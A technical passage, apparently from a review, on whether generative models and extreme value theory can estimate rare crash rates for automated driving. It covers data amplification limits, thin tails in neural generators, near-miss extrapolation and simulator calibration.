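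Matchev and colleagues accept the measurement but explain it differently. Counting the points in each range is an inefficient way to use 100 points, and an analyst could smooth them first. Training a GAN on the points and sampling from it is one way of smoothing them, so it is a way of analysing the 100 points and cannot do better than the best analysis of them. They give the example of an analyst who throws away half of the data. A GAN trained on all the data would make up for the loss and show a G of 2, but the analyst could avoid the loss by keeping the data.

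They add that many smooth curves fit the same points, and the points do not show which one is right. Butter and colleagues could calculate G only because they knew the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice. Matchev and colleagues would accept a claim of amplification if its proponents predicted the uncertainty of the generated data without using the true distribution, checked that the prediction was not too small, and showed that the predicted uncertainty was smaller than that of the training data alone.

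Sampling is often the only practical way to estimate how often a complicated driving program will crash in a traffic model, because the rate cannot be calculated from the model's formulas. The program also adds information that the traffic record lacks. Matchev and colleagues allow this kind of use, in which a generative model replaces one stage of a longer simulation, as long as that stage is not the main source of uncertainty. For crash risk, the traffic model probably is the main source, because crashes depend on what the surrounding drivers do in rare situations.

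### Two proposed limits

*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies how much a dataset can be enlarged before an expert notices. An amplifier receives *n* real points and returns a larger set. A verifier, who knows the true distribution but has not seen the original points, then accepts or rejects that set. The verifier must accept a set of entirely real points at least three-quarters of the time, and the amplifier wins if the verifier accepts the enlarged set at least two-thirds of the time.

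If the distribution has *k* possible outcomes, an amplifier given *n* real points can add about n/√k more, up to a constant factor, and Axelrod and colleagues proved that no method does better. With 1,000 real points and 10,000 possible outcomes, that is roughly ten extra points. For a normal distribution in *d* dimensions with an unknown mean, the number is about n/√d. Learning either distribution well takes a number of points proportional to *k* or *d*, respectively, so amplification can work with far too few points to learn the distribution.

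For *k* outcomes, the amplifier simply draws extra points from roughly the same mix as the originals and shuffles them in, so many of the additions are repeats. If the verifier could see the original points, the amplifier would have to learn the distribution to win. Axelrod and colleagues state that the enlarged set contains no new information, though it may help analysts whose methods use data inefficiently.

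The simplest case of sample amplification, tosses of a biased coin, is the closest to a crash rate, since each trip either ends in a crash or does not. An amplifier, which generates a larger sample from a smaller one, can enlarge a set of *n* tosses by some fixed fraction, but not by an arbitrarily large factor. Otherwise an analyst could enlarge the set, count the heads and estimate the bias more precisely than *n* tosses allow. Enlarging a list of trips marked "crash" or "no crash" therefore cannot give a more precise crash rate than the original trips allow. Any gain has to come from richer data, such as how hard drivers brake and how much room they leave, together with a model that connects those data to crashes.

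Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, propose a limit on G, which they derive from histograms. A histogram of *N* points can have up to about √N bars before random noise dominates its shape, and needs at least about the cube root of *N* bars to avoid blurring it. If a model learns from *N* points at the finest resolution they support, √N bars, it can usefully generate up to N^1.5 points, because a histogram of that many points needs at least √N bars. The largest useful G is therefore √N. For 2,000 training points, that is about 45, or about 90,000 generated points.

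The bars stay as wide as before, so the larger sample shows no finer detail. Watts and Crow tested the limit with a crude amplifier that copied 2,000 points from a normal distribution and moved each copy at random within its bar. The enlarged set stayed close to genuine data up to a G of about 45, then diverged. The small difference below that point came from the tail, which the copies reproduced badly. For a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, the match worsened from a G of about 7 unless they first took logarithms of the data. They also advise against training a second model on amplified data, because the original sample's resolution carries over.

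They found the same limit in Butter and colleagues' results, where the error stopped falling at about N^1.5 generated points, but those points were worth only a few hundred real ones. The limit is better read as how many points are worth generating than as how many real points they replace. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe it as a bound for methods with no built-in assumptions, and a strong assumption can take G far beyond it.

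### Estimating G without knowing the truth

Bahl and colleagues offer two ways to estimate G without a large set of held-back real data. One, averaging amplification, starts with a region of interest, such as all cut-ins closer than five metres. They train several networks on the same data, or one Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each network, or each set of weights drawn from the Bayesian network, gives an estimate of the region's probability. They use the variance between these estimates, after subtracting sampling error, as an estimate of the squared model error.

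If the average estimate is *p* and this variance is σ², then n_equiv = p(1 − p)/σ², because an estimate from counting among *n* real points has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose ten networks, each trained on 3,000 cut-ins, give an average estimate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Then n_equiv is 0.01 × 0.99/0.001², or 9,900, and G is 3.3.

Differential amplification looks for any difference between the generated and the training data. The researchers train a classifier to distinguish the two sets, which reduces each point to one score. They measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. If both sets came from the same distribution, the average distance would be about 0.87 × √(1/n + 1/n_train), where *n* and n_train are the sizes of the generated and training sets. The researchers measure the distance for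 a very large generated set and define n_equiv as the value of *n* at which the formula gives that distance.

This formula flattens quickly as G grows. With 1,000 training points, it gives 0.0288 for 10,000 generated points (G = 10) and 0.0275 for an unlimited number, so the two cases are almost impossible to distinguish.

In one test, Bahl and colleagues scattered points around a circle and divided them by distance from the centre into 20 bands with equal numbers of points. G was 2.6 in a band near the inner edge. In the outermost band it fell below 1, and in a four-dimensional version it was close to zero, so the training points alone described that band better than the model did. The averaging method correctly predicted this failure.

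They also trained networks on about 500,000 simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. They examined a range of very high energies that contained about 0.08% of the collisions, or some 400 training examples. Using the differential method and a large test set, they found that a standard transformer had a G of 0.06 in this range. A network trained on the same data, but with a true law of physics (the symmetries of special relativity) built into its design, had a G of 1.7. Over all the collisions, the two networks had G values of only 0.0004 and 0.03, because the classifier then detected every small fault.

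Bahl and colleagues warn that if the training set is too small for reliable uncertainty estimates, the estimate of G is also unreliable and may be too optimistic. Datasets of dangerous driving are often that small. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that an ensemble also cannot reliably show the error from a poor choice of architecture, since every network in it makes much the same mistake.

Diefenbacher and colleagues also distinguish between simulated and measured data. Physicists who amplify a simulation know the laws they programmed into it. Measurements, including recorded traffic, may contain features that nobody has noticed, and Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot simply amplify measured data.

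### A worked example in the tail

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 measurements of how drivers brake, scaled so that the variance is 1, and wants the probability of a value above 4. The researcher assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and estimates only its mean. If the assumption is right and the true mean is 0, the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about one in 32,000. Only about 3% of samples of 1,000 measurements would contain such a value, so the researcher can't get a useful estimate by counting how often one occurs.

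The fitted mean has a standard error of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. A small shift in the mean changes the probability of exceeding 4 by about the shift times the height of the normal curve at 4, which is 1.34 × 10⁻⁴. The standard error of the estimated probability is therefore about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 13% of its value. To get the same precision by counting, the researcher would need about 56 values above 4, which takes about 1.77 million measurements. Dividing by the 1,000 real ones gives a G of about 1,800.

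Bahl and colleagues use the same fitted curve for their first example, which estimates the share of values between 0 and 0.5, and Matchev and colleagues use a similar curve to estimate the mean. Comparing these cases shows how much G depends on the question.

| Quantity that the fitted curve estimates | True value | G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of a value above 2 | 2.3% | 8 |
| Chance of a value between 0 and 0.5 | 19% | 70 |
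| Chance of a value above 4 | 0.0032% | 1,800 |

For the mean, the 1,000 measurements already give the best possible estimate, so a model adds nothing, as Matchev and colleagues' theorem implies. For the tail, nearly all the information comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. The gain shrinks quickly if the researcher assumes less. If the researcher must also estimate the variance from the data, G for values above 4 falls from about 1,800 to about 200.

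Suppose the assumption is wrong, and the measurements follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, which is a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails. The two curves nearly agree on ordinary events. The chance of a value above 2 is 2.5% for the t distribution and 2.3% for the normal one. But the real chance of a value above 4 is now 1.8 × 10⁻³, while the fitted model still gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The model's estimate is 56 times too low, and drawing more points from it does not correct the error.

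On the same measure of error, the fitted model is now worth only about 580 real points, so G is 0.58. Always answering "zero" would be worth about 560. More training data would not help, because the model's error does not come from its mean. With 100,000 measurements, the model would still be worth about 580 real points, and G would be 0.006.

The averaging estimate of G would not reveal any of this. Normal curves fitted to different samples of 1,000 differ only in their means, by about 0.03, whether or not the data are normal, so the estimate would still be about 1,800. In this example the record does contain a warning, because 1,000 values from the t distribution include an average of 1.8 above 4, compared with 0.03 under the normal model. Much rarer events would leave no such warning in a record of that size.

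### Why neural generators have thin tails

A neural network's design often produces a tail similar to a normal curve's, even though the researcher did not choose that shape. Many generators start from normally distributed random numbers and transform them. Networks made from standard parts are Lipschitz functions, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the change in the input. The stretching limit that keeps the tails of a normalizing flow thin is one example.

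Jaini and colleagues proved the general result in 2020, and Hickling and Prangle state it simply in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024). A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, and light-tailed otherwise. If the input to a Lipschitz function is light-tailed, so is the output. For example, if the generator's Lipschitz constant L is 2, it can produce a value 20 units from its central output only when the random input lies at least 10 standard deviations out, which happens less than once in 10²² draws.

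The difference between the two kinds of tail grows farther from the center. For the t distribution in the worked example, the chance of a value above 8 is about 24 times smaller than the chance of one above 4. For the normal distribution, it is 50 billion times smaller.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extend the result to GANs, VAEs and diffusion models with normal noise. They prove that the chance that an output falls more than *t* from its average in any given direction is at most 2e^(−t²/C²), where C grows with the network's Lipschitz constant and the spread of the noise. The bound holds for any finite network, so adding training data or enlarging the network cannot produce heavy tails.

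GANs and a diffusion model trained on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, reproduced the centre well but generated none of the outlying values. A VAE trained on the same data did not converge. In a second test, a GAN trained on 4,096 days of returns from two US stock indices captured the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. If a GAN's random input is bounded, its output is bounded too. In *Pareto GAN* (2021), a GAN with uniform noise as input was trained on heavy-tailed data and never generated a value outside ±15.

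Some evidence points the other way. *Deterministic diffusion models for Lagrangian turbulence* (2025) describes a diffusion model that starts from normal noise and generates particle paths in turbulent fluid with accelerations of more than 50 standard deviations. This is consistent with the theorem because C can be very large, especially for a diffusion model, where it depends on the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the steps. The theorem fixes how fast the tail must eventually fall, but that fall may begin beyond any event that matters. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) likewise finds that ordinary normal noise handles data whose probability density falls exponentially well. The difficult cases have a power-law tail, where doubling the distance divides the probability by a roughly constant number.

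How far this applies to driving depends on the quantity being modelled. Tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car by only about 10 metres per second squared, so a model of braking needs the right frequencies between ordinary braking, at perhaps 2, and that limit, but not an unlimited tail. A model such as NeuralNDE outputs a new variance for each vehicle at every step. A mixture of narrow and wide normal curves produces extreme values more often than a single normal curve with the same overall variance, so the model's tail may be thicker than that of one fitted curve.

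If a simulator's distribution of driving behaviour has too thin a tail, dangerous manoeuvres will be too rare, while errors that build up over a rollout can make crashes too frequent. An uncorrected simulator's crash rate may therefore be higher or lower than the real one.

### Models with heavier tails

The most direct remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues used a Student-t distribution in normalizing flows, and others have since done the same in diffusion models. Wakatsuki and Shimazaki (2026), in *Self-Regulating Annealing in Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, found that random sampling from such a model reproduces the heavy tail only if the amount of noise at each step depends on the current point. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) lists other versions that use Cauchy noise, sudden jumps and other heavy-tailed processes. Researchers have usually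 had to derive a separate training method for each kind of noise.

Heavier-tailed noise also makes learning harder. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) shows that it lets a diffusion model start from a better approximation of its noisy endpoint, but that training errors build up over the denoising steps and may outweigh this gain when data are limited, as they are in crash estimation.

Hickling and Prangle keep the normal noise and add a final layer that stretches the output into a power-law tail. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, instead compresses the data before training. Each value *x* becomes log(1 + |x|) with its original sign, so 4 becomes 1.6 and 400 becomes 6.0. An ordinary flow-matching model learns the compressed values, and the program reverses the transformation after sampling. This reversal does the extreme stretching outside the network,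 so the Lipschitz limit no longer applies to the final output.

Pachebat compared this method with specialised heavy-tailed flows on 144 artificial distributions, with 10,000 training points each. In ten dimensions, its typical relative error for the average of the worst 1% of values was 0.23, against 0.42 for the best specialised flow. It was also more stable, failing badly in 2% of runs on the heaviest tails in 100 dimensions, while the others failed in 46% to 59%.

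The most extreme level compared was the value that one point in 1,000 exceeds, and the training sets had about ten points beyond it. The test therefore shows that the method learns a tail that the data cover thinly, but does not show how well it extrapolates beyond them. *Robust Generative Learning with Lipschitz-Regularized α-Divergences Allows Minimal Assumptions on Target Distributions* (2024) objects that the output of an earlier GAN for financial data, which also took logarithms and then reversed them, is not truly heavy-tailed. Tam and Dunson's theorem suggests why. The network's tail is no thicker than a normal one on the logarithmic scale, so reversing the logarithm gives at most something like a log-normal tail, which is thicker than a normal tail but eventually falls faster than any power law.

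*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) corrects a trained diffusion or flow-matching model without retraining it. Far out in a heavy-tailed distribution, a point's distance from the centre becomes nearly independent of its direction, so the method can correct the extremes separately from the rest of the distribution. In tests on weather and wildfire data, the correction covered the extremes much better and needed few samples to fit.

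All these methods allow a model to have a heavy tail, but someone still has to estimate how heavy it is, usually from a handful of extreme values. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded values exceed some threshold, and the chance of exceeding *c* times the threshold is 0.01 × c^(−α). An estimate of α from ten values has a standard error of about α/√10, or 32% of α. If the true α is 3, the chance of exceeding ten times the threshold is one in 100,000. An estimate of α one standard error too low would put that chance at one in 11,000, and an estimate one standard error too high would put it at one in 890,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolation, helps analysts choose the threshold and state the uncertainty, but the estimate still depends on the same ten values.

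## Estimating crashes from near misses

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes happen by extrapolating from near misses, even if the record contains no crashes. Engineers first used it to design structures that must withstand rare forces. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a coastal barrier that must last a hundred years when the engineer has only ten years of sea-level readings. The engineer fits a curve to the highest readings and extends it to levels nobody has recorded. In traffic, the readings measure how close two road users came to colliding, and the analyst extends the curve to the point of collision.

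Estimating crashes from near misses suits synthetic driving data because a generative model learns from records with many near misses and few or no crashes. The near misses it generates may therefore be realistic even where its crashes are not.

### From near misses to a crash rate

The analyst takes the smallest TTC (or PET) in each encounter and reverses its sign, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values. A TTC of 0.8 seconds becomes −0.8, and a value of 0 or more is a crash. The analyst then chooses a threshold *u*, such as −1, and keeps only the encounters above it, in this case those with a TTC below 1 second.

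Let *y* be the distance by which an encounter passes the threshold. For almost any smooth distribution, the values of *y* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough, much as averages of many measurements approximately follow a normal distribution. Under this curve, the chance that a near miss goes at least *y* beyond the threshold is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

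The scale σ is positive, measured in seconds here, and sets how quickly encounters become rarer just past the threshold. The shape ξ has no unit and controls the far tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at a distance σ/|ξ| past the threshold. A crash lies at y = −u, so the chance that a near miss is a crash is (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ). Multiplying this by the number of near misses per mile gives the crash rate.

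Suppose a vehicle has 200 encounters per million miles with a TTC below 1 second, and the scale is 0.25 seconds. With a shape of −0.2, the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is (1 − 0.2 × 1/0.25)⁵, or 0.2⁵, which is 0.00032. The estimate is then 0.06 crashes per million miles. The table shows how the estimate changes when only the shape changes.

| Shape ξ | Encounters below 0.5 seconds, per million miles | Estimated crashes per million miles |
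|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 9 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 16 | 0.06 |
| −0.1 | 21 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 27 | 3.7 |
| +0.1 | 32 | 6.9 |

Raising the shape parameter from −0.2 to +0.1 doubles the number of encounters below half a second but multiplies the crash estimate by about 108. At −0.25 or lower, the curve ends at or before the crash point, so the estimate is zero no matter how many near misses the vehicle has.

The threshold also affects the estimate. A threshold too far from the crash point includes ordinary driving, to which the formula does not apply, while one too close leaves few encounters. If the formula holds beyond one threshold, it also holds beyond any stricter one, with the same shape but a different scale. In the example with a shape of −0.2, a threshold of 0.5 seconds leaves 16 near misses and a scale of 0.15 seconds, and the estimate is still 0.06. Analysts therefore refit the curve at several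 thresholds and look for a range over which the shape stays steady.

An older version of the method, block maxima, divides the record into blocks and keeps only the most extreme value in each. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) points out that this discards useful data when a block contains several close calls. With the threshold method, successive near misses may share a cause, as when one car stops suddenly and three behind it brake hard. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. To address this, the 2023 paper lets each extreme value depend on the one before it.

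### Why small records cannot fix the shape

A record of 100,000 miles would contain only about 20 of the near misses in the example. On average, 1.6 encounters would fall below half a second if the shape were −0.2, and 3.2 if it were +0.1, a difference that chance could easily hide.

For the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of near misses. If the true shape is −0.2, this is 0.18 with 20 near misses and 0.06 with 200. The analyst estimates the scale from the same data, and errors in the two partly cancel because a fit that overstates the shape tends to understate the scale. Even so, with 200 near misses, one standard error in the crash estimate is a factor of about nine in either direction. Reducing that to a factor of 1.65 takes about 4,000 near misses, or 20 million miles.

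Reaching a standard error of 10% would take about 500 million miles using near misses and 1.6 billion miles counting crashes directly, so the amplification factor is only about 3. Using near misses saves more driving when crashes are a smaller share of them. If the shape parameter is 0 and one near miss in 22,000 is a crash, the fit needs about a thirteenth of the miles that counting needs.

An analyst can generate as many synthetic near misses as computing time allows, but the shape of the distribution fitted to them will reflect any errors in the driving model, such as simulating very hard braking too rarely.

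### Comparisons with recorded crashes

The early studies used human traffic and examined one type of crash at a time. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes how, in 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko linked PET to right-angle crashes at urban junctions without using crash records. Earlier work had assumed that a fixed share of near misses become crashes, but their method estimated that share from the variation in PET values. For this research, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* used eight-hour recordings of traffic at signalised junctions. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports that the researchers measured the encounters by hand, frame by frame, because software could not read the video accurately enough. It also found a significant relationship between the number of PET events and the number of recorded crashes.

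Later studies extended the method to other manoeuvres. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* fitted PET values from 4,189 lane changes, first with blocks and then with a threshold. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* compared the same two approaches for head-on collisions during overtaking, using the smallest TTC to the oncoming vehicle.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Daniel Åsljung and colleagues in Sweden tested the method on a fleet that drove 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles). Because the cars had human drivers, the researchers could compare the estimated rate of rear-end collisions with a rate from crash statistics, and they found the estimate reasonable. They could not have checked it against the fleet's own crashes, because drivers at the Michigan rate would average only half a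 crash of any kind over that distance.

The crash estimate depended on how the researchers fitted the curve. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) reports that a fit to only the few most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average, and attributes this to their training as test drivers. That may be right, but a curve fitted to so few events could also give a low estimate because it had the wrong shape. The comparison with national statistics cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

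The estimate also depends on how closeness is measured. TTC reaches zero at the moment of collision, but a collision can become unavoidable well before that. If a car closes on a slower one at 2 metres per second with a TTC of 0.5 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared avoids the crash. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the same TTC would require braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres can achieve on dry asphalt. TTC alone doesn't show that the second case is more dangerous.

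The brake threat number divides the braking needed to avoid a collision by the most the vehicle can achieve, so at 1 the driver can no longer avoid the crash by braking. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that a measure based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more robust results than one based on the collision itself. That comparison used only part of the fleet's data. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, by Åsljung and Fredriksson, used the full 250,000 km and again found that the choice of measure significantly changed the conclusions.

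In the 2017 thesis, Åsljung lists three open issues: other types of collision, the effect of sensor errors on the estimate, and whether the method works for automated vehicles as it does for human drivers. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce test driving in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and called this method very promising. They found no established criteria for choosing the measure of closeness. Their main doubt was whether a given vehicle's data meet the theory's mathematical conditions.

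More recent work studies vehicles with driver assistance or automation. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars and estimates the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals account for the limited number of near misses, but not for the possibility that the fitted curve stops holding between the near misses and the crash point.

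Other researchers use the sensors of autonomous vehicles to record near misses in the traffic around them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study that did this on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a 2026 extension that added near misses with roadside objects. The earlier work on Waymo data, *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, treated each pair of vehicles as a block and kept only its smallest TTC, so that one encounter was not counted in every frame. Its model also let the risk vary with speed and steering angle, because sudden swerves can surprise following drivers.

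### A test with synthetic near misses

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) fitted the theory to near misses that a generative traffic model simulated at five signalised junctions in Leeds. The developers trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, and nobody tuned it to the five junctions. The researchers simulated an hour at each junction five times, in ten-second segments, at weekday morning peak traffic volumes. Each simulated hour took about ten hours of computing. They compared the estimates with the crashes between vehicles that police recorded within 20 metres of each junction from 2021 to 2023.

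When the researchers fitted each run separately and averaged the results, all five estimates fell within the 95% interval for the junction's real crash rate, and the average error was 0.61 crashes a year. When they pooled the five runs before fitting, three of the five estimates fell within the interval, and the average error was 0.56. They also tested two standard rule-based traffic models, again without tuning them to the junctions, and got only invalid or zero estimates. Earlier studies that got useful estimates from such models had first fitted them to recorded traffic at each site.

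Estimating a rate within the interval at all five junctions is less demanding than it sounds, because the intervals are wide. The junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in all, between one and eight each. At the junction with one crash, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65.

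The fits were unstable. At one junction, the estimated shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five runs of the same simulation. At another, averaging the estimates from separate runs gave 1.79 crashes a year, while pooling the same data gave 0.01. A difference this large is to be expected, because the crash estimate is so sensitive to the shape parameter that one or two runs with a higher value can dominate the average.

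The published formula also appears to leave out the number of near misses in the simulated time. It multiplies the chance that a near miss is a crash only by the ratio of a year to the simulated time, whereas Åsljung's version in effect multiplies by the number of near misses too. At the busiest junction for crashes, the pooled fit implies that about one near miss in 280 is a crash. If the five simulated hours contained 50 near misses beyond the threshold, including their number would give about 300 crashes a year. The paper's estimate is 2.11, and police recorded 2.67. The calculation also treats every hour of the year as having peak traffic, which pushes the estimate up. The agreement with police records is therefore weak evidence that the method measures absolute crash rates, even if the near misses were realistic.

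The study gives firmer evidence against counting simulated crashes directly. The model produced 27 crashes in five hours at the busiest junction, which scales to 47,304 a year, or nearly 18,000 times the recorded rate. Another junction had one simulated crash, equivalent to 1,752 a year, and the other three had none. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute these results to the scarcity of crashes in the training data.

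### Whether crashes are extreme near misses

Every estimate of this type assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states this assumption and places ordinary interactions, near misses and collisions on one scale of intensity. Li and colleagues object that the theory relies on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail.

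The assumption fails if some crashes have no near-miss counterpart. In a typical near miss, a driver notices the danger late and brakes hard. A driver who is asleep, or software that has not detected the vehicle ahead, does not brake at all and crashes unless the vehicle ahead moves away. Suppose the vehicle in the example has a shape of −0.2, so its near misses imply 0.064 crashes per million miles, but once every 2 million miles its software also fails to see a stopped lorry and drives into it. The true rate is then 0.56 crashes per million miles, almost nine times the estimate. Recording more near misses would make the 0.064 figure more precise but would not account for the crashes into stopped lorries.

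How researchers select near misses can make this worse. According to *Crashing Left vs. Right*, SHRP2 defined a near-crash as an event that required someone to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. That definition excludes events in which an inattentive driver avoids a crash by luck, without anyone braking or swerving.

*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) used extreme value statistics to test for this kind of bias in the 100-Car study, an earlier American project that recorded everyday driving. Two methods both found a severe discrepancy in the events where the recorded car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. This is the strongest evidence against the assumption, and it concerns the same type of collision for which Åsljung found reasonable agreement. Selection may explain part of the discrepancy, because the 100-Car researchers selected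 near-crashes as separate events, whereas Åsljung measured closeness continuously.

Defenders of the assumption reply that many crashes differ from near misses only in degree. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) argues that a near-crash easily becomes a crash if the following driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard, even when the vehicle in front behaves the same way. The paper still added only near-crashes that resembled a recorded crash, and reweighted the data so that they would not distort the crash distribution.

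*A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, 2016) uses one simple model to describe braking in 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses, including cases with distracted drivers. How drivers braked depended strongly on the urgency of the situation, measured by how fast the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view. This supports a common mechanism among drivers who brake. It provides little evidence about drivers who never brake, and it does not show that the two groups occur in the proportions that a fitted curve would predict.

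The objection is weaker for crossing traffic, because two drivers who never notice each other can still miss by luck. Suppose each car takes 0.5 seconds to cross the same patch of road, and the two arrive at unrelated times. They collide if they arrive less than 0.5 seconds apart, and have a PET below 1 second if they arrive between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds apart. There is then about one crash for every two such near misses. PET includes these near misses even though nobody reacted, so it is a better basis for estimating right-angle crashes than a count of evasive manoeuvres. But in the worked example there was only about one crash for every 3,000 near misses. If a few unaware drivers are mixed with many attentive ones, a single curve fitted to all of them will mainly describe the attentive ones.

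For automated vehicles, some engineers propose measuring how close the software came to a wrong decision instead of how close the vehicle came to a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe two such proposals for estimating how often emergency braking systems brake without cause. A similar measure for missed objects could identify near misses for silent failures, such as when the software detects a lorry only just in time. It would require access to the software's internal data, which outside researchers rarely have, and if the software never registered a lorry, the record would still contain no warning.

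Studies comparing crashes with near-crashes have not settled how the two are related. Writing about cycling in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes*, Dozza describes the relation as still unknown. Seacrist (2020) argues that researchers need both kinds of event to learn which driving errors end in a crash and which in a near-crash. If the mix of errors differs between the two, an analyst could fit a separate curve to each kind of error, but the groups that matter most would be the smallest. In a study of pedestrian safety, Kalantari, Chaudhry and Roussou (2026) note that the serious conflicts most likely to be closely related to crashes are rare.

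## Fitting simulated crashes to real crash records

A traffic model that learns only from ordinary driving usually produces crashes at the wrong rate, often far too high, as the simulated junctions in Leeds showed. Yan and colleagues report that SimNet, an earlier learned simulator, also produces crashes much more often than real traffic, and that their own behaviour network's crash rate was wrong by several orders of magnitude until they corrected it. The simulated rate can also be too low. For example, a vehicle tested among drivers who leave unrealistically large gaps looks safer than it is.

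Researchers have two main ways to fit simulated crashes to real ones. They can calibrate the simulator by adjusting it until chosen statistics, such as its crash rate, match real records, or they can build simulated crashes from records of real ones. Both methods use the scarce crash data that researchers hoped to do without, so it matters which results come from the simulation and which come from the records.

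### Accepting or repairing predicted crashes

Yan and colleagues took the first approach in 2023 with NeuralNDE, their model of the Ann Arbor roundabout. At each 0.4-second step, the behaviour network proposes a new position for every vehicle, and a module called the conflict critic checks whether any two vehicles would overlap. If so, the module accepts the crash with a probability that depends on the crash type, such as rear-end or sideswipe. Accepting the crash ends the run; otherwise, a safety mapping network moves the two vehicles apart and the simulation continues.

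The safety mapping network approximates a simple physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along the directions they are heading. Yan and colleagues applied the rule to many random situations and trained the network to reproduce the resulting corrections to the vehicles' positions. The network changes the proposed positions only if they would cause a crash.

The researchers set the acceptance probabilities in two steps. First, they ran the simulation with a single probability for all crash types, multiplied that probability by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one, and repeated the process until the two rates agreed. For example, if the first guess is 0.01 and simulated crashes are five times too frequent, the next guess is 0.002. Then they multiplied the probability for each crash type by its share of real crashes divided by its share of simulated ones.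 If rear-end crashes make up 20% of the police reports but only 10% of the simulated crashes, their acceptance probability rises from 0.002 to 0.004.

This method can only remove crashes. An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so if the behaviour network rarely or never produced some type of crash, no setting would add the missing ones. The method can also require many repairs. If the network crashed a thousand times too often, the program would have to repair a crash about every 8 kilometres of driving, or for roughly one in 80 vehicles driving 100 metres through the roundabout. Each repair leaves two vehicles very close together, so a poor repair rule would distort the near misses even if the crash rate were right.

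The real roundabout had 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre. In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, 3% more. Both rates are about 65 times the Michigan average per mile, since this roundabout had the fourth-highest crash rate in the state and vehicles there are constantly merging. The real rate is an estimate from a limited number of crashes. If police had recorded 200 crashes, chance alone would make the rate uncertain by about 7%, so a match closer than that would be little evidence of a more accurate simulation.

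The procedure also needs a crash record for each place. Yan and colleagues trained a second model on an open dataset of traffic at a roundabout near Aachen, Germany, but could compare only its ordinary driving with reality. To show that the approach could cover a road network, they used learned models to simulate an intersection and a roundabout, and connected the two with roads on which vehicles followed fixed rules. They compared this network with reference traffic from SUMO, a conventional traffic simulator, on speeds, distances and near misses but not crash rates.

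### Tuning how often drivers make mistakes

Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the causes of crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Their simulated drivers behave normally, except that at each step every driver has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. A driver who ignores the car ahead may run into it, and one who ignores a car in the next lane may cut it off. Dangerous left turns and conflicts at roundabouts arise in the same way.

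The design draws on research on the causes of crashes that classes 41% of driver errors as recognition failures, 33% as bad decisions, 11% as poor execution and 7% as sleep-related. Ignoring a neighbouring car is a natural way to represent a recognition failure, but it is less suited to a driver who sees the other car and misjudges the gap, because that driver may still brake, but too late.

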